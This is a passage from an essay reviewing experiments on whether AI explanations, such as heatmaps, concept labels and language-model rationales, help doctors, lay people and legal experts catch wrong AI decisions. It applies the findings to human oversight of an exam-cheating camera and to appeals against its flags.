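The boxes gave an overall advantage of about 5 percentage points because most of the advice was right. In the example with 1,000 candidates, by contrast, only nine of the exam camera's 29 flags were against cheats. If invigilators behaved exactly like these physicians, they would make the right decision on 45.1 per cent of flags with boxes and 44.5 per cent with typical examples. The exact figures wouldn't carry over from X-rays to exam halls, but the boxes' advantage would still be smaller when most flags are false, so a good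 explanation has to help people reject false flags.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 participants, mostly physicians and some medical students, AI diagnoses with eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes, written reports and chatbot conversations. They deliberately made half of the diagnoses wrong. Across all formats, participants trusted half of the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants rated them only 2.73 out of 5 for understandability.

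Participants gave the highest rating, 4.18, to a box combined with a written report, yet 32 per cent of their diagnoses with this format were false and another 20 per cent were partly false. They saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format, so the ranking may partly reflect how difficult those X-rays were. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can like an explanation and still make mistakes with it than it is for the ranking.

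### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Concept-based explanations should suit dermatologists, who already diagnose melanoma by looking for named features. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that detects such features, including grey patterns and black dots at the edge of a mole. The model diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two features that indicate melanoma. The explanation names the features and outlines where the model detected them.

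The 116 clinicians in the study first diagnosed pictures without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18 per cent. Their accuracy hardly changed, with no significant improvement.

Their agreement with the model also rose slightly, from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent of cases. When the model was wrong, it rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. That second increase could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that higher trust helps patients. Trust helps them only if it rises more for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones.

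A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures each, first with the model's diagnosis and then with its explanation too. Thirty-four did better with the explanation, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. The model showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier version had shown every feature it predicted. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the earlier version's longer explanations may have confused people.

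The improvement may have other causes. The new model was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for each picture. They also saw the same pictures twice, always with the explanation the second time, so a second look alone may have helped some of them. The researchers think this is unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the evidence for that comes from radiology.

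The table compares people's accuracy in four experiments when they saw only the AI's answer and when they also saw an explanation. The melanoma figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that people identified correctly.

| Task | Explanation | AI's answer only | With explanation | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, biased model | Heatmap | 61.7% | 63.9% | No |
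| Brain scans | Heatmap | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |
| Melanoma, 2024 | All predicted features, with outlines | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Most confident explanation only | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |

In the 2025 study, the researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. Participants' eyes came to rest on the screen more often when they disagreed with the model than when they agreed, which suggests that they looked harder when something seemed wrong. The averages were 22.7 and 16.7 times with explanations, and 19.6 and 14.2 without. Since the pattern also appeared without explanations, they can't be the reason for it.

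### Written reasons compared with heatmaps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, though most weren't radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well, 20 with a written explanation as well, and 20 with both.

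A rationale generator trained on radiology reports wrote the text explanations. Over all the X-rays, no format was significantly better. But when the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with text alone than with text and a heatmap together, and 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone. Participants still preferred the text. They ranked heatmaps last, below having no explanation, and thought the model with heatmaps was 17 per cent less accurate than the model with text, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

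Three radiologists also rated how medically correct each explanation was, which is a different matter from its faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, and named the four possible combinations:

| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| AI is right | Confusing | Convincing |

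An explanation full of mistakes can reveal that the AI is wrong, but a largely correct one can mislead people by making a wrong suggestion look sound. In the misleading cases, people given a text explanation were about 10 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than people given no explanation. Text and a heatmap together worked best in the revealing and convincing cases, where accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than with no explanation.

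A hospital can't show doctors only revealing and convincing explanations, because it doesn't know in advance when the AI is wrong. Making the text more medically correct wouldn't be enough either, because if the suggestions didn't also improve, some revealing explanations would become misleading. The provider would have to connect the text to the classifier's own evidence, so that doctors could see when a suggestion rested on a bad reason.

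Text explanations don't always mislead people. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave them 20 cases with CT or MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, an older language model that can also process images. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

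The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the advice about as often as those who received the plain diagnosis (30.4 and 30.6 per cent). With the list of five, 80.0 per cent chose the wrong diagnosis at the top. The lists were only slightly longer than the step-by-step explanations, so length alone did not cause this difference.

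Better advice may account for part of the gain. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. In cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. But this left fewer cases to compare, and an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step explanations.

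The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Specialists are better at noticing a false statement about a scan, and step-by-step reasoning gives them several statements to check. Kayser and colleagues gave shorter rationales to less specialised readers, and the generator wrote those rationales after the classifier had chosen its answer.

### Why fluent text can increase over-reliance

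Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may rely too much on text because it sounds assertive or human. The misleading cases suggest that true details can also make a false conclusion more believable. Suppose an invigilator reads that the candidate "is holding a small, dark device with a lit screen, which indicates a phone". He looks at the frame and finds the device, the screen and the hand. Because these details are correct, he accepts the conclusion too, although the same details describe a glucose meter.

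With a heatmap, he would have to identify the object himself. The text names it for him, which helps if the camera's identification is correct and does harm if it is wrong.

References can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered medical questions both with and without a language model. Their accuracy was 70.8 per cent without it and 82.6 per cent with it. The researchers also calculated two rates that show where this gain came from:

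uptake = wrong answers changed to the model's correct answer / wrong answers for which the model's advice was correct

resistance = correct answers kept despite the model's wrong advice / correct answers for which the model's advice was wrong

Physicians' uptake of good advice and resistance to bad advice were both about 64 per cent overall. When the model cited a source that the physicians considered supportive, uptake rose from 34 to 77 per cent, but resistance fell from 92 to 35 per cent. However, physicians decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already agreed with the model may have been more likely to decide that it did. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* therefore doesn't prove that the citations caused the whole difference.

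Average accuracy can hide this trade-off. If the model is usually right, its users become more accurate overall even as they lose the ability to catch its mistakes. Someone responsible for oversight needs to know both the users' overall accuracy and how often they catch the model's mistakes, because catching mistakes is the reason for having a human in the process.

### What human oversight would require

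Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should remain aware of automation bias. These experiments suggest that adding an explanation to the screen won't keep them aware of it by itself. A persuasive explanation may even make it harder for them to stay aware, especially if they are invigilators with little time.

Looking at the picture first doesn't seem to be enough either. Physicians in Prinster and others' experiment had to open the X-ray before seeing any advice, but still got most cases wrong when the advice was wrong. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Buçinca and others (2021) found that people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the software used "cognitive forcing", steps that make them stop and think. The exam system could ask the invigilator to write down what the candidate was holding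 before it showed the score or the explanation. The invigilator would then have to notice and resolve any conflict between his own description and the camera's.

A university would have to test its oversight to know whether it worked. It could stage scenes with phones, meters and calculators, mix the resulting flags with flags from real exams, and count how many false flags the invigilators rejected and how many correct ones they confirmed. It would need both counts because an invigilator who dismissed every flag would reject all the false ones but also miss all the cheating.

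Asking invigilators how much they trust the camera would be easier but much less informative. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that in a 2021 study by Gaube and others, clinicians could say they were sceptical of AI advice and still rely on it. Prinster and others found that the type of explanation changed physicians' performance without significantly changing how useful they considered the advice.

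It is also unclear who benefits most from explanations. In a later study by Gaube and others, less experienced clinicians benefited most. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining moles under magnification benefited slightly more, and the 2025 study found no relationship between benefit and years of experience. A university therefore shouldn't assume that explanations can replace training.

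Explanations also take time to read. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, clinicians spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with both text and a heatmap. An invigilator with 30 seconds for each flag would have less time than these clinicians spent even without an explanation. If the university adds an explanation without giving him more time, he may read it instead of looking at the candidate's desk.

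### People without professional training

Lay people can't rely on medical knowledge, so they depend more on the explanation. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiment with words printed on pictures, people shown heatmaps did little better than chance at identifying what a network had used to make its decision.

Later experiments with heatmaps gave similar results. Chu and others (2020) asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces. Seeing a model's estimate made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap, even a random one, had no significant effect on their accuracy or trust. This matters for decisions about people because it suggests that lay readers may not notice when a heatmap is worthless.

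HIVE, an evaluation by Sunnie Kim and others (2022), tested heatmaps and prototype-based explanations. People tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations did not let them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. A prototype explanation might therefore make the flag on the exam candidate look more justified without helping an invigilator see the mistake.

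Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Colin and others (2022) found that how much heatmaps helped with this varied widely between tasks. Heatmaps can help when a model has an obvious shortcut, such as using the background, but may not help people anticipate subtler mistakes. Hase and others (2020), whose work Kayser and colleagues discuss, found that people's preferences for explanations did not correspond to how well they could predict a model's behaviour.

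Concepts seem to improve understanding more reliably, as in Achtibat and colleagues' test with black borders, but they don't necessarily improve decisions. In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow study, seeing concepts gave people no significant advantage over seeing only the model's answer.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap, LIME or LRP. The counterfactual images produced significantly better understanding, trust and satisfaction. People may find an altered picture easier to use because they can compare it with the original instead of learning what a heatmap's colours mean. But higher trust isn't necessarily an advantage, and these measures don't show whether the participants would have overturned a wrong decision.

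*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides encouraging evidence about written explanations, although its task used text instead of images. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60 per cent of the time.

| Help from the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% |
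| Answer with probabilities | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2 per cent of the correct answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Both rates were the highest of the four conditions, so the explanations reduced under-reliance and over-reliance. Since 60 per cent of the answers were correct, overall accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5 per cent.

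One likely reason is that the page contained everything needed to check the argument. Participants could compare each step with the question and notice any that didn't follow. An invigilator with only a blurred frame couldn't check "phone in hand" in this way. Even with the best explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### From understanding to a successful appeal

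None of these image experiments tested whether people could challenge a decision about themselves. Participants diagnosed patients, guessed people's ages or judged what a model had done.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *The explanation dialogues*, but they used a credit application instead of an image and asked lawyers instead of customers. They contacted about thirty experts on data protection law, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts acted as a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations for two rejected customers. The model had correctly classified one customer as a high credit risk and misclassified the other.

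Each expert saw SHAP values for the model as a whole and two of three explanations of the individual decision. The three were SHAP values for the customer, counterfactuals from DiCE, and if-then rules from a program called LORE. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Several thought plain text would be clearer than a chart.

The experts considered the general SHAP values unsuitable for contesting a decision because they contained no information about the individual customer. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but most doubted they would show whether it was lawful and fair. One expert noted that a customer could use them to check that the bank had entered her data correctly. Another thought they would please customers by showing how to improve their chances, but would not help anyone detect discrimination.

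The experts disagreed about whether the individual SHAP values would help customers challenge a decision. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". For example, a customer may learn from a chart she otherwise can't follow that income mattered, find that the bank had recorded her income wrongly, and win her challenge. Customers who do understand a clear explanation may still have no evidence against it.

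State and colleagues deliberately chose a small group of specialists and don't claim that their results apply generally. The specialists gave informed opinions about what customers could do, but the study didn't measure what customers did. It also assumed that the bank gave truthful explanations voluntarily, which leaves out the conflict that Bordt and colleagues consider most important.

The medical results don't transfer directly to the exam candidate either. An explanation can mislead a doctor about whether a lung has collapsed because she doesn't already know. The candidate knows what she was holding, but she needs to learn what the university accuses her of. She could learn this from an explanation even if it didn't improve an invigilator's accuracy.

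Over-reliance becomes a danger again when her appeal reaches the exam board. Its members weren't in the hall, and they may read the camera's fluent explanation before they hear from her. If they behave like the clinicians in these experiments, the explanation that helped her answer the accusation could also persuade them that the accusation was true. The board could reduce this risk by looking at the footage and the meter before reading the explanation.

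Researchers measuring successful challenges would have to count everyone harmed by a wrong decision, including people who never appealed. Suppose the camera flags 20 honest candidates and the university annuls their papers. If it sends them heatmaps, eight appeal and four win. If it sends confidently worded letters instead, five appeal and four win. The success rate of appeals is 80 per cent with letters and 50 per cent with heatmaps, but in either case 16 honest candidates' papers remain annulled.
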